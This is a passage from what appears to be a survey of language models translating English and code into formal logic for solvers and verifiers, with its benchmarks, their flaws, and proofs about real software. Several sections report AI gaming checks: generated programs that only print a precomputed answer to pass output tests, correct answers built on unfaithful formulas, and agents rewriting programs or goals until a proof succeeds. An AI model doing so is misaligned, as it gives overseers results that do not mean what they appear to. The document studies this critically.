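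*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a handwritten grammar of English to produce a second translation. A program derives the possible readings of a sentence from the grammar and converts them into formulas. Z3 then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The tool rejects the formula only if it has found every reading and none matches. It abstains when the search is incomplete or the sentence has a construction it can't handle.

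On several reasoning benchmarks, the tool was almost always right when it gave a verdict, and it outperformed both language-model judges and translation back into English. Language models corrected 4.8% of faulty formulas without its feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they also saw the closest reading from the grammar.

Checking a formula against several readings matters because many sentences are ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that all students read the same book or that each read some book, possibly a different one. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. Their tool accepts a formula that matches any of these readings, so a formula can pass even if the author meant something else. The tool's logic also has no functions or equality, so it cannot express a typical postcondition about a calculated result.

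### Human review

Anyone who checks a formula against a requirement someone else wrote has to interpret the English as well as the formula. Fan and colleagues report only "fair" agreement between the people who compared specifications for VeriFast, and most of the disagreements were in the cases that started from English.

Three reviewers gave one translation from Zhang and colleagues' experiment scores of 10, 5 and 2. The original statement is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks almost the same, but Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. The textbook implicitly assumes that all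 the matrices are invertible, but the translation omits this assumption.

A reviewer who doesn't know the library's convention can easily miss this error when reading the formula. The zero matrix makes it obvious, which is another reason to show reviewers concrete cases as well as the formula.

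## Compared with a language model that reasons alone

Delegating a question to a reasoning engine takes extra work and can introduce new errors, so it is worthwhile only if the answers are better than those a language model gives by reasoning in prose. Most experiments that compare the two use logic puzzles and scheduling problems written in English. These have known answers but are much simpler than most programs. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark about programs, code-logic-bench, but its answer key comes from CodeLogician itself.

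### The systems of 2023

In three systems from 2023, a language model translates English into logic and a solver finds the answer. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, gives the language model a description of the solver's notation and a few worked examples, and it has four solvers for different kinds of problem. SatLM, by Ye, Chen and colleagues, uses the solver Z3. LINC, by Olausson, Gu and colleagues, uses the theorem prover Prover9 and takes a majority vote over several translations of the same problem.

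Pan and colleagues compared Logic-LM with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are the results for GPT-4, in percent:

| Problem set | Content | Correct, chain of thought | Correct, Logic-LM | Formulas that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Chains of rules about invented creatures | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | Chains of rules in simple English | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
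| FOLIO | Arguments written by experts | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | Putting objects in order | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| AR-LSAT | Puzzles from a law school admission test | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

Logic-LM did better on four of the five datasets but much worse on PrOntoQA, even though the solver could run every formula there. A solver can easily solve these problems when it has a faithful formula, so nearly all of the errors must have come from the translation.

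On AR-LSAT, GPT-4 rarely wrote a formula that Z3 could run. When Z3 couldn't run the formula, Logic-LM fell back on chain-of-thought reasoning. The formulas that ran gave the right answer 60% of the time. They account for only about 20 percentage points of Logic-LM's 43% accuracy, and chain-of-thought reasoning accounts for the rest.

Pan and colleagues report relative gains over chain-of-thought prompting that average 18.4% across three language models. The models that did better on their own gained less. Recalculated from the published scores, the gains are about 25% for ChatGPT, 20% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for GPT-4.

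The gain was larger for problems that needed more reasoning. On ProofWriter, it rose from 7.1% for questions that needed no inference to 39.4% for those that needed up to five steps. A longer chain of inference gives a language model more chances to make a mistake, while translating the problem stays about equally hard.

Error messages from the solver helped GPT-4 write more formulas that ran, but did not improve their accuracy. On FOLIO, revisions raised the share of formulas that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but about 80% of the formulas that ran gave the right answer both before and after revision. A solver returns no error message for a formula that is well formed but wrong. In one puzzle, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote that Dan ranked higher than Eve.

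### The solver's notation

Early results depended heavily on which solver a team had chosen. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, gave four language models the same problems to translate for Z3, Prover9 and Pyke, a simple engine for if-then rules. They allowed no revisions and no fallback, so a translation that failed to run counted as a wrong answer. These are the percentages of correct answers on ProofWriter, for questions whose answer can be true, false or unknown:

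| Language model | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 |

GPT-4o came last of the four models with Z3 and first with the other two solvers. Only 75% of its Z3 translations ran, but almost all of those gave the right answer, so its errors were in notation rather than logic. Someone who tested only GPT-4o with Z3 might have concluded that solvers are of little use. Small details of notation can decide such results. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM on ProofWriter, the share of translations that ran fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket.

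Solvers also lack common sense. Lam and colleagues give the premise "People like Mark love bbq" and ask whether Mark is human. A person infers that he is, but a solver can't, because the premises don't include that fact. The language model has to add the missing fact when it translates the problem, and it may add a false one.

Some apparent translation errors are disagreements about what an English sentence means. GPT-3.5 translated "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars" as a formula that rules out only that he is from both. Lam and colleagues call this a mistake and propose "exactly one of the two" instead. But read literally, the sentence also allows Marvin to be from neither, so GPT-3.5's version is defensible.

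### The problem's wording

A translation can also fail because English has several words for the same thing. Suppose a text states that every student has a library card and that Anna is a student. A language model might translate this as:

- ∀x (Student(x) → HasCard(x))
- Student(anna)

From the rule that every student has a card and the fact Student(anna), a solver derives HasCard(anna). If the text calls Anna "a pupil" instead, the language model may write the fact as Pupil(anna). No rule connects Pupil with Student, so the solver can't derive that Anna has a card. Someone reasoning in prose would hardly notice the change of word.

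Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, call this problem symbol drift. They reworded problems from six sets without changing their meaning, making at most two changes per problem, and had GPT-4 translate them for Logic-LM's solvers. These are the average drops in accuracy:

| Change | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pronouns or descriptions in place of names | 27 |
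| Synonyms | 22 |
| A different part of speech, such as a noun for a verb | 13 |
| A different sentence structure, such as passive for active | 11 |

The standard problem sets hide this weakness because most of them use the same phrase each time they mention the same thing. As a remedy, Li and colleagues have the language model keep a table that assigns one symbol to all expressions with the same meaning. They report that this improved accuracy across tasks and models.

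Source code is less prone to symbol drift, since a program has to use the same name each time it refers to the same variable. The wording of comments and requirements, however, varies as much as in any other English text. One requirement may use "customer" and the next "client", and an agent that models them as two kinds of people could fail to prove a true goal.

### Letting the language model choose the solver

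Logic-LM's designers decided in advance which solver would handle each problem set. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let the language model choose. Their system classifies each problem, assigns it to Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or the constraint solver MiniZinc, and then has the language model write the formula.

The team mixed five problem sets, including one about matching patients to clinical trials. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the expected solver at least 98% of the time. The choice mattered, because with randomly assigned solvers GPT-4o's accuracy was only 29.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1's was only 32.8%.

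With GPT-4o, the full system answered 92.1% of the problems correctly, compared with 75.1% for the best method without a solver. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 73.4% and 67.2%. Xu and colleagues report these gains as "17%" and "6%", meaning percentage points.

The comparison for DeepSeek is doubtful because some of its scores without a solver are implausibly low. On PrOntoQA, every answer is either true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. DeepSeek scored 7.8% when asked directly and 2.2% when the prompt also named the type of reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't parse many of its answers. The method behind the 67.2% scored 91.2% on PrOntoQA, but similar problems may have lowered its scores on the other sets.

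The averages also combine problem sets with very different results. On ProofWriter, solvers raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.3% to 94.7%. On FOLIO, whose English is much more natural, solvers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.0% to 69.1% and DeepSeek's from 73.5% to 52.0%. Solvers helped when problems were easy to translate but needed long chains of inference, and lowered accuracy when translation was the hard part.

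A language model has to be fairly capable before it can benefit from a solver. Three small models mostly failed to write valid formulas, and scored between 8.0% and 26.2% with solvers. Xu and colleagues then trained them on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations, which raised their scores to between 41.0% and 59.6%. Even after this training, only Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B did better with solvers than without, by 3.6 points.

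### Stronger reasoning models

A language model may also become so good at reasoning that a solver adds little. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compared the two methods on 100 tasks that involve moving blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4o found 33 correct plans by planning directly and 60 by writing formal descriptions of the tasks for a planner to solve. In a version with unfamiliar wording, it found none directly and 70 with the planner. The planner did not give the same advantage to o3-mini, which is trained to reason at length before it answers and planned well on its own.

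*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly found that solvers help weaker models, such as CodeLlama-13B, and help with problems that require repeated trial and error, such as hard logic-grid puzzles.

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) made the most systematic comparison with reasoning models. Six language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, scheduled meetings, planned trips and solved logic-grid puzzles. Each model either gave a solution directly or wrote a program to find one, using plain Python or Z3. For the scheduling and travel problems, the team wrote out every constraint by hand and used a script to check each solution against them, so the check was independent of both methods.

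Writing a program gave worse results than solving directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, according to the paper's abstract. The body of the paper reports 12 of 16 combinations for reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others, for a total of 16, not 15. Programs gave worse results in these cases even though the models could revise them up to five times after an error or a failure to find any solution. Plain Python did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, although Z3 is designed for this kind of problem.

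In theory, formalization should handle large problems much better than reasoning alone, because the solver does the search and the language model's work should grow slowly with problem size. If n unknowns can each take d values, there are dⁿ possible solutions to search but only n + d unknowns and values to list. For example, ten meetings and eight time slots give about a billion possible schedules but only 18 items to list.

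In practice, accuracy fell steeply for programs too. In 10 of 12 combinations, the models solved less than half as many problems at the highest number of constraints as at the lowest. Most of the errors that Amonkar and colleagues examined were wrongly written constraints, such as a start time used as an end time. Every constraint must be right for the solver's answer to be reliable, so failure becomes more likely as the number of constraints grows. If a model writes each constraint correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of them right in 82% of problems with 10 constraints but in only 45% of problems with 40.

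Stronger models also need less symbolic help when they verify software. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that tries to verify programs using suggested facts, some from a language model and some from fixed rules. On 323 harder problems, the rule-based suggestions produced a net gain of 36 solved problems with Llama-3.1-8B and none with GPT-OSS-120B, which came up with the same provable facts itself. The experiment doesn't test whether a language model could do without the engine, since every version of the system still needed proofs.

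### Models that solve the problem before formalizing it

A higher score with a solver doesn't prove that the solver did the reasoning. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined what three reasoning models wrote before they produced a program. The prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of 2,000 cases the models tried out values for the unknowns, and usually reached a complete answer.

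Most programs then computed the answer again, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 of these only printed it. A program that prints a correct answer passes any test that checks only the output. When the answer in the model's reasoning was wrong, 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were correct, compared with none of the 19 that printed an answer.

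To prevent this, the team replaced the values in scheduling problems with names such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the programs ran. The models then wrote 97% less text solving the problems themselves, and accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence that the programs could find the answers without the models' help, at least for problems whose values are easy to separate from their structure.

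A correct answer can also come from an unfaithful formula. In *SAT-RL* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to use a solver through training with rewards. Without a reward for faithful formulas, the model answered 91.2% of test problems correctly, but only 80.6% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the right ones. So in at least 10.6% of the problems, the answer was right but the formula was wrong. With that reward, the figures rose to 97.2% and 94.0%.

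### code-logic-bench

Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 50 Python programs, which they call models, and three questions about each. The programs represent systems that change over time, such as a warehouse controller, the safety system of a nuclear reactor and the handshake that opens a secure internet connection. Typical questions are how many distinct scenarios exist, under what conditions something happens, and whether a property always holds.

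Five language models answered the questions from the Python code alone. For the other side of the comparison, CodeLogician translated the programs into IML, and a language model composed answers from ImandraX's proofs and region decompositions. Four further language models then judged how well the five models' answers matched CodeLogician's. They used seven metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Metric | What the judges compared | Mean score |
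|---|---|---|
| State space estimation | Number of scenarios | 0.186 |
| Coverage completeness | Share of scenarios covered | 0.490 |
| Edge case detection | Share of unusual cases found | 0.597 |
| Outcome precision | Exactness of the conditions given | 0.613 |
| Direction accuracy | Correctness of the conclusion | 0.635 |
| Decision boundary clarity | Share of boundary conditions identified | 0.695 |
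| Control flow understanding | Grasp of branches, priorities and overrides | 0.746 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.601, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.589. The other three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok Code Fast 1, and the lowest score was 0.53. Lin and colleagues subtract these scores from CodeLogician's 1.0 and report that CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points. The lower figure should be 40, based on Opus's score, and they give 40 elsewhere in the paper.

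CodeLogician scores 1.0 by construction, because its answers, as Lin and colleagues state, "serve as ground truth for evaluation". If CodeLogician mistranslated a program, its wrong answer would still earn full marks, and a language model that had read the Python correctly would lose points. The gap in scores therefore measures how much the language models' answers differ from CodeLogician's, but not how often CodeLogician is wrong.

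Errors in the key could come from the translation into IML or from the final prose answer, as with the effective rate in the trading-fee case. The benchmark also doesn't score each language model separately when it works with CodeLogician, so it can't show whether a weaker model would use the tool less well.

### One program in detail

The language models' answers do contain real errors, as one of the published examples shows. The program decides whether to approve a transport route and whether to activate emergency routing. It activates emergency routing when at least three of these four conditions hold:

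- the cargo is worth more than 100,000;
- the delivery deadline is under 24 hours;
- the route costs less than 1,000;
- the route takes less than 72 hours.

One question is whether an approved air route always gets emergency routing if it meets the conditions on value and deadline. Air transport takes 8 hours, and bad conditions multiply this by at most 3, so it never takes more than 24 hours. Air routes therefore always meet the condition on travel time as well. That makes three conditions, which is enough whatever the cost. ImandraX proved that such a route always gets emergency routing.

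GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also answered yes. Grok Code Fast 1 answered no because it overlooked that the travel time always stays below the limit. Claude Opus 4.5 first answered no, then corrected itself after calculating the maximum travel time. Anyone can confirm that "no" is wrong by checking the arithmetic, without trusting CodeLogician.

All five models correctly answered another question, about when the program rejects ordinary cargo by air. It does so only when there is a hurricane and either a war zone or sanctions. Those conditions appear explicitly in the code, whereas the limit on travel time can only be found by combining several numbers.

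### Counting scenarios

The largest differences were in the number of scenarios. For the same program, the benchmark asks how many distinct routing scenarios exist for sea transport under geopolitical tensions. ImandraX found 117 regions. The formula for the score is

score = 1 / (1 + log₂(d + 1)),

where d is the difference between the model's number and ImandraX's. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60, so d is 57, log₂ 58 is about 5.86, and the score is 1 / 6.86, or 0.146. GPT-5.2 answered 3, which is much further off, but its score of 0.127 is only slightly lower.

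Lin and colleagues chose a logarithm to penalize errors by orders of magnitude more than small absolute differences. But the formula uses the absolute difference, not the ratio. An answer of 1,010 when the key has 1,000 is off by 1% and scores 0.22, while an answer of 1 when the key has 3 is off by a factor of three but scores higher, at 0.39.

The question has no single right answer. Gemini multiplied three levels of tension by five kinds of weather and four types of cargo to get 60. Splitting each of these combinations at the limits for cargo value and deadline gives 240, a reasonable count of the situations the program distinguishes. Counting only different outcomes would give a handful. An answer of 240 would score 0.126, slightly below the score for GPT-5.2's answer of 3.

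ImandraX's decomposition has 117 regions, a number that depends partly on how the programmer wrote the code. A language model that reads only the Python would have to guess how ImandraX divides it, so a low score here is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

This also affects coverage, edge cases and decision boundaries, whose totals come from the decomposition. An edge case is any region that meets at least one of five criteria, one of which is having three or more conditions. An ordinary region of the transport program, with hazardous cargo at sea in clear weather under sanctions, already has four conditions before counting the limits on value and deadline. By this definition, most of the program's regions are probably edge cases.

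### The judges and the models tested

The four judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast. Lin and colleagues average the judges' scores to reduce the bias of any single judge, but this doesn't remove errors that the judges share. All four compared the answers with CodeLogician's, so if CodeLogician was wrong, they would all tend to penalize a correct answer.

The judges also had to do a lot of interpretation. If a model gave a range, they used the midpoint, and if it described combinations without a total, they worked out the total. For a yes-or-no question, a correct conclusion with flawed reasoning earned 0.75, and an incorrect one that mentioned relevant factors earned 0.25. An average of 0.635 for direction accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the models answered 63.5% of such questions correctly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges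 introduce some variability, and plan to add tests generated from the regions. Those tests would make the scoring repeatable, but they would contain any errors in the IML models unless someone checked them against the Python code.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, all from 2025, and attribute the weak results on scenario counts to "fundamental architectural limitations" of language models. Five models with similar scores on a question with no single answer cannot support such a general claim. Newer models might well do better on questions like the one about air routes, where Claude Opus 4.5 only needed to check its own arithmetic. The scenario counts might improve less, because even a better reasoner has no way of knowing how ImandraX divides the program.

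Lahiri's experiment with 206 Python programs, described earlier, is better evidence about code because the programs were already labeled correct or buggy. The system that used proofs was more accurate on the programs it decided than the language model alone was on all of them, but it left 78 undecided, and these may have been the harder ones.

### What a fair test would need

The answer key should be independent of both CodeLogician and language models. For small programs, it can come from running the original Python. The sea transport question involves 60 combinations of tension, weather and cargo, and two limits split each combination into four cases, for a total of 240. After a person had checked that the code contains no other limits on these inputs, a script could run the program on every case and record the results. For larger programs, the testers could plant bugs and confirm each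 one with an input that triggers it. Properties that are supposed to hold for every input would need a proof about the Python itself, or at least a separate model that experts had checked.

The questions should have answers that don't depend on how an engine divides the inputs. A tester could ask for the exact conditions under which emergency routing is active, rather than for the number of scenarios. A script could then apply the stated conditions to many inputs and compare the results with the program's. Such a check would also replace the judges for most questions.

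Each language model should answer the same questions in three ways: by reasoning in prose, by writing and running ordinary Python, and by using the engine. The Python condition matters because much of the engine's benefit may come simply from running code. A model that can run the transport program on 240 cases doesn't need a theorem prover to find out what the program does. An engine should have a clear advantage when there are too many inputs to try, as with lists of any length. All three conditions should have the same time and money budget, and "undecided" should be counted separately from wrong answers.

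The test should also check whether the engine did the reasoning. The placeholder method that Amonkar and colleagues used for scheduling problems could work for programs too. The tester would replace limits such as 100,000 and 72 with names, let the agent write its formal model, and fill in the numbers only when the engine runs. If accuracy stayed the same, the agent could not have worked out the answer beforehand. Running every method on several wordings of each question would show whether symbol drift reduces the engine's accuracy more than the same rewording reduces the accuracy of a model that reasons in prose.

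## Results on real software

Specula found bugs in working systems, but it needed a long procedure of logging, trace validation and repair. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the coding assistant Claude Code at Anthropic, reported similar success with a couple of short prompts. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. The work led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions.

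### Finding bugs with an unchecked model

A race condition is a bug that appears only when concurrent operations happen in an unlucky order. For example, one task might check that a connection is open and then send a message, while another task closes the connection. In ordinary tests, the send nearly always comes right after the check, so the tests pass. A model checker also tries the order in which the connection closes between the check and the send, and the program writes to a closed connection.

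A formal model can be useful even if it isn't entirely faithful to the code. A developer can try the failing order on the real code, and if the code fails too, the bug is real whatever else is wrong with the model. If the code works, the developer has lost some time. But if the language model wrote the check and the send as one indivisible step, the bad order doesn't exist in the formal model, and the model checker can't find it.

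Tolmach and Klaus therefore call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not show that the code is correct. They give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to choose which property to prove, such as memory safety or first-in-first-out order. Someone also has to decide whether memory allocation can fail, which operations are indivisible, and whether a function that the queue calls may call the queue again. If the prompt is short, the language model makes most of these decisions itself, and a valid proof may rest on a wrong one.

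The 16 fixes are valuable even without any claim of correctness. It is less clear how much the formal models contributed, because Opus 5.5 might have found many of the same bugs by reading the code. Tolmach and Klaus think formalization helps because it forces a person or a language model to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. That is plausible, but testing it would require a second run in which Opus 5.5 looked for bugs without writing formal models.

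### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A month later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that passes the generated bytes to the library. A typical one looks like this:

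```c
int fuzz_entry(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  parse(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function with one input after another. To turn the test into a theorem, one keeps the function and replaces the generated inputs with all possible inputs. If B is the compiled program, the theorem is:

for every byte string d shorter than 64 MB, B exits normally when run on d.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crashes, memory-safety errors or failed assertions. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them against the theorems.

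A fuzzer that tried a million eight-byte inputs per second would need about 585,000 years to try all 2⁶⁴ of them. Real fuzzers choose their inputs cleverly and find many bugs much sooner, but they can't prove that no bugs remain.

Fuzz tests also avoid much of the difficulty of writing specifications. They already exist, and "does not crash" means the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser, so nobody has to describe what each library is for. But the property is weak, since a parser that rejected every document without crashing would satisfy it. The theorem is stronger if the test contains an assertion. For example, a test might compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it equals the original. A failed assertion counts as a failure, so the theorem then includes the claim that decompression always recovers the data.

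According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Where Claude had to change a library, the proof applies only to the repaired version, not to copies people had already installed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove safe.

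The project also included two proofs of much stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the standard that defines the zlib format. It also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal semantics of CPython, the standard implementation of Python.

That semantics could have been wrong, and CPython has no official formal definition to check it against, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. The proof connects the interpreter to the semantics for all programs in the subset, and the test is evidence that the semantics describes CPython.

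### What a fixed semantics removes

CodeLogician uses a language model to translate Python into IML, so if the translation is wrong, the proof is about code that behaves differently from the original. In the proofs about the 123 libraries, the theorem is about the compiled program, and a formal semantics of RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors, defines what every instruction does, so the proofs don't depend on a language model's interpretation of the program.

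For instance, this closes the gap between Z3's unbounded integers and the integers in a running program. A RISC-V register holds a fixed number of bits, w, and the semantics defines addition modulo 2ʷ. Adding 1 to the largest unsigned value gives 0, so the checker will reject any proof that a + 1 is always greater than a. Claude can't leave out overflow, because it is part of the instruction's definition.

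The table shows which errors can still lead to a valid proof that doesn't apply to the program:

| Error | Language model writes the formal model | Compiled code with a fixed semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Misread statement or missing error path | Possible in every translation | Excluded |
| Wrong assumption about a library's code | Possible | Excluded for code inside the compiled file |
| Compiler bug | Possible | Excluded for this compiled file |
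| Wrong model of the processor or operating system | Possible if the property depends on them | Possible, but the same model serves every proof |
| Property too weak | Possible | Possible |
| Bug in the proof checker | Possible | Possible |

The compiler bug is notable because even seL4's original proof assumed a correct compiler. A correct mechanical translator for source code would also rule out misreadings, but not compiler bugs.

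The remaining errors are easier to look for. A mistake in the RISC-V semantics would affect all 239 theorems, but people need to review that semantics only once. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) also argues that the checker and the machine model are one-time work, and that the statement about each program is much shorter than its proof. For other proofs that rest on the official RISC-V specification, the Ethereum Foundation's list of what one still has to trust includes the specification itself, the tools that convert it into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms.

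A fixed semantics also prevents the cheating Lahiri observed, where agents rewrote the program or the goal until a proof succeeded. Claude changed some programs to repair them, but each change produces a different compiled file, which anyone can compare with the original.

### The distance to the software people run

The machine model describes a single thread running a static binary, a file that contains all the library code it needs, with 64 MB of memory. It excludes dynamic linking (loading libraries from separate files when the program starts) and faulty hardware. Because of the memory limit, the theorem also doesn't cover inputs above 2 GB, which may be the only ones that break code that stores a length in a signed 32-bit integer.

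Few people run these binaries. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and link them dynamically with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas the proofs used a smaller one called musl. A mistake in a library's source code would probably cause a crash on both RISC-V and x86, so the proofs are still good evidence about the source. But they don't guarantee that an x86 binary is safe. For example, C leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may delete a check such as `if (x + 1 < x)`. If the RISC-V compiler kept the check and the x86 compiler deleted it, only the RISC-V program would be safe.

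Leip's companies, Zellic and V12, are working on x86 binaries linked with glibc, which are much harder to reason about. In musl for RISC-V, the function that compares two strings has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected for the team's processor has 316, including 45 jumps. glibc compares strings during startup, so every program linked with it has to run code like this. Before the program's own code begins, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V.

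After about six weeks of work by language models with expert guidance, the team published a proof that covers runs of one small program from start to exit. The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's `main` function ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, and it assumes a specific processor and a kernel that never refuses a request for memory. The result shows that such proofs are possible on x86, but not yet that they are routine.

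### Proofs about Signal

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. The proofs use a formal semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones, so they also concern the compiled code.

One of the properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation becomes secret again after a theft, once the two sides have exchanged new keys. A program could lose either property without crashing, for instance by keeping an old key in memory, so proving only that it doesn't crash would be too weak here.

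These properties need a specification written for Signal, which an agent wrote with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so the proving agents could not weaken the theorem.

DeepMind also tested whether the system would notice known mistakes. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news article, reports that the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is much more informative than a failed attempt to prove security. However, two bugs are too few to estimate how many the method would catch, and the team may have written the specification with these bugs in mind.

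According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs concern a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages. They do not cover group chats or the rest of the Signal app.

### Testing verified software

Fuzzing a verified program gives some idea of how well such proofs hold up in practice. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude-assisted fuzzing campaign against a version of zlib written and verified in Lean. jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026) quotes the results. In 105 million runs, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the application's own code. It found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

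The absence of memory errors is a good result for the proofs, but users of the program would still have been exposed to the overflow. A proof about the compiled file would have had to cover the runtime, because the file includes the runtime's instructions. This is a practical advantage of working with machine code, although it makes the proof longer.

Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 accepted as a proof of the theorem because of a bug. Anthropic's formalization of the real proof has 13 million lines of Lean. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Public proof files limit the damage from such a bug, because anyone can recheck them with the repaired version or a separately written checker.

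### Bugs that don't crash

A logic bug makes a program do the wrong thing while it appears to run normally, as when the shop's program gives a standard customer the larger discount. A fuzzer can detect a crash in any program, but it can detect a wrong discount only if someone has first stated the rule that the program should follow.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and reports that the simplest methods worked best. The team looked for both unknown bugs and bugs that developers had already fixed. The article's summary doesn't identify the four methods, so it is unclear whether formal modelling was among those that did worse, and the result isn't evidence for or against it.

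An earlier experiment comes closer to a comparison, because its agent wrote general properties but tested them instead of proving them. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude read a function's code, name and documentation and infer what should always be true of the function. The agent then used the tool Hypothesis to generate inputs and look for a counterexample. CodeLogician similarly turns comments into verification goals, but testing with Hypothesis needs no formal model because it runs the original Python.

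One bug it found was in the numerical library NumPy. The function `numpy.random.wald` sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution it draws from contains only positive ones. This happened because the function subtracted two nearly equal floating-point numbers, which lost most of their accurate digits. The bug would not have appeared in a formal model that uses exact real numbers, such as one in IML. NumPy's developers accepted the fix.

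Another report was wrong because the agent had misunderstood what a function was for. The agent had inferred that `easter`, in the library python-dateutil, should always return a Sunday. For some years the function does not, if the user asks for the Julian calendar, and the library's maintainers replied that they intended this. Only the maintainers could correct the misunderstanding. A theorem prover would not have helped, because it would have found the same years as counterexamples.

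Such misunderstandings were common. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of them and judged 56% valid and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. When the language model ranked the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid, so this fairly simple step removed most of the false alarms from the reports people would read first. These figures come from a 2025 model, and newer ones probably do better.

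### Local models and loop invariants

All of the projects above used large commercial models, which means sending source code to another company. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, a study from June 2026, tested whether smaller models on a single local machine can do useful verification work. Its system, VerIbmc, proves properties of C programs with the verifier ESBMC and uses the language model only to suggest loop invariants. Here is a simple case, in which n is at least 0 and overflow is ignored:

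```c
int x = 0, y = 0;
while (x < n) { x = x + 1; y = y + 2; }
assert(y == 2 * n);
```

A verifier can check the assertion for one pass through the loop, or ten, but n may be any number. An invariant covers all of them at once. Here a suitable one is `x <= n && y == 2*x`, and ESBMC has to confirm three things about it:

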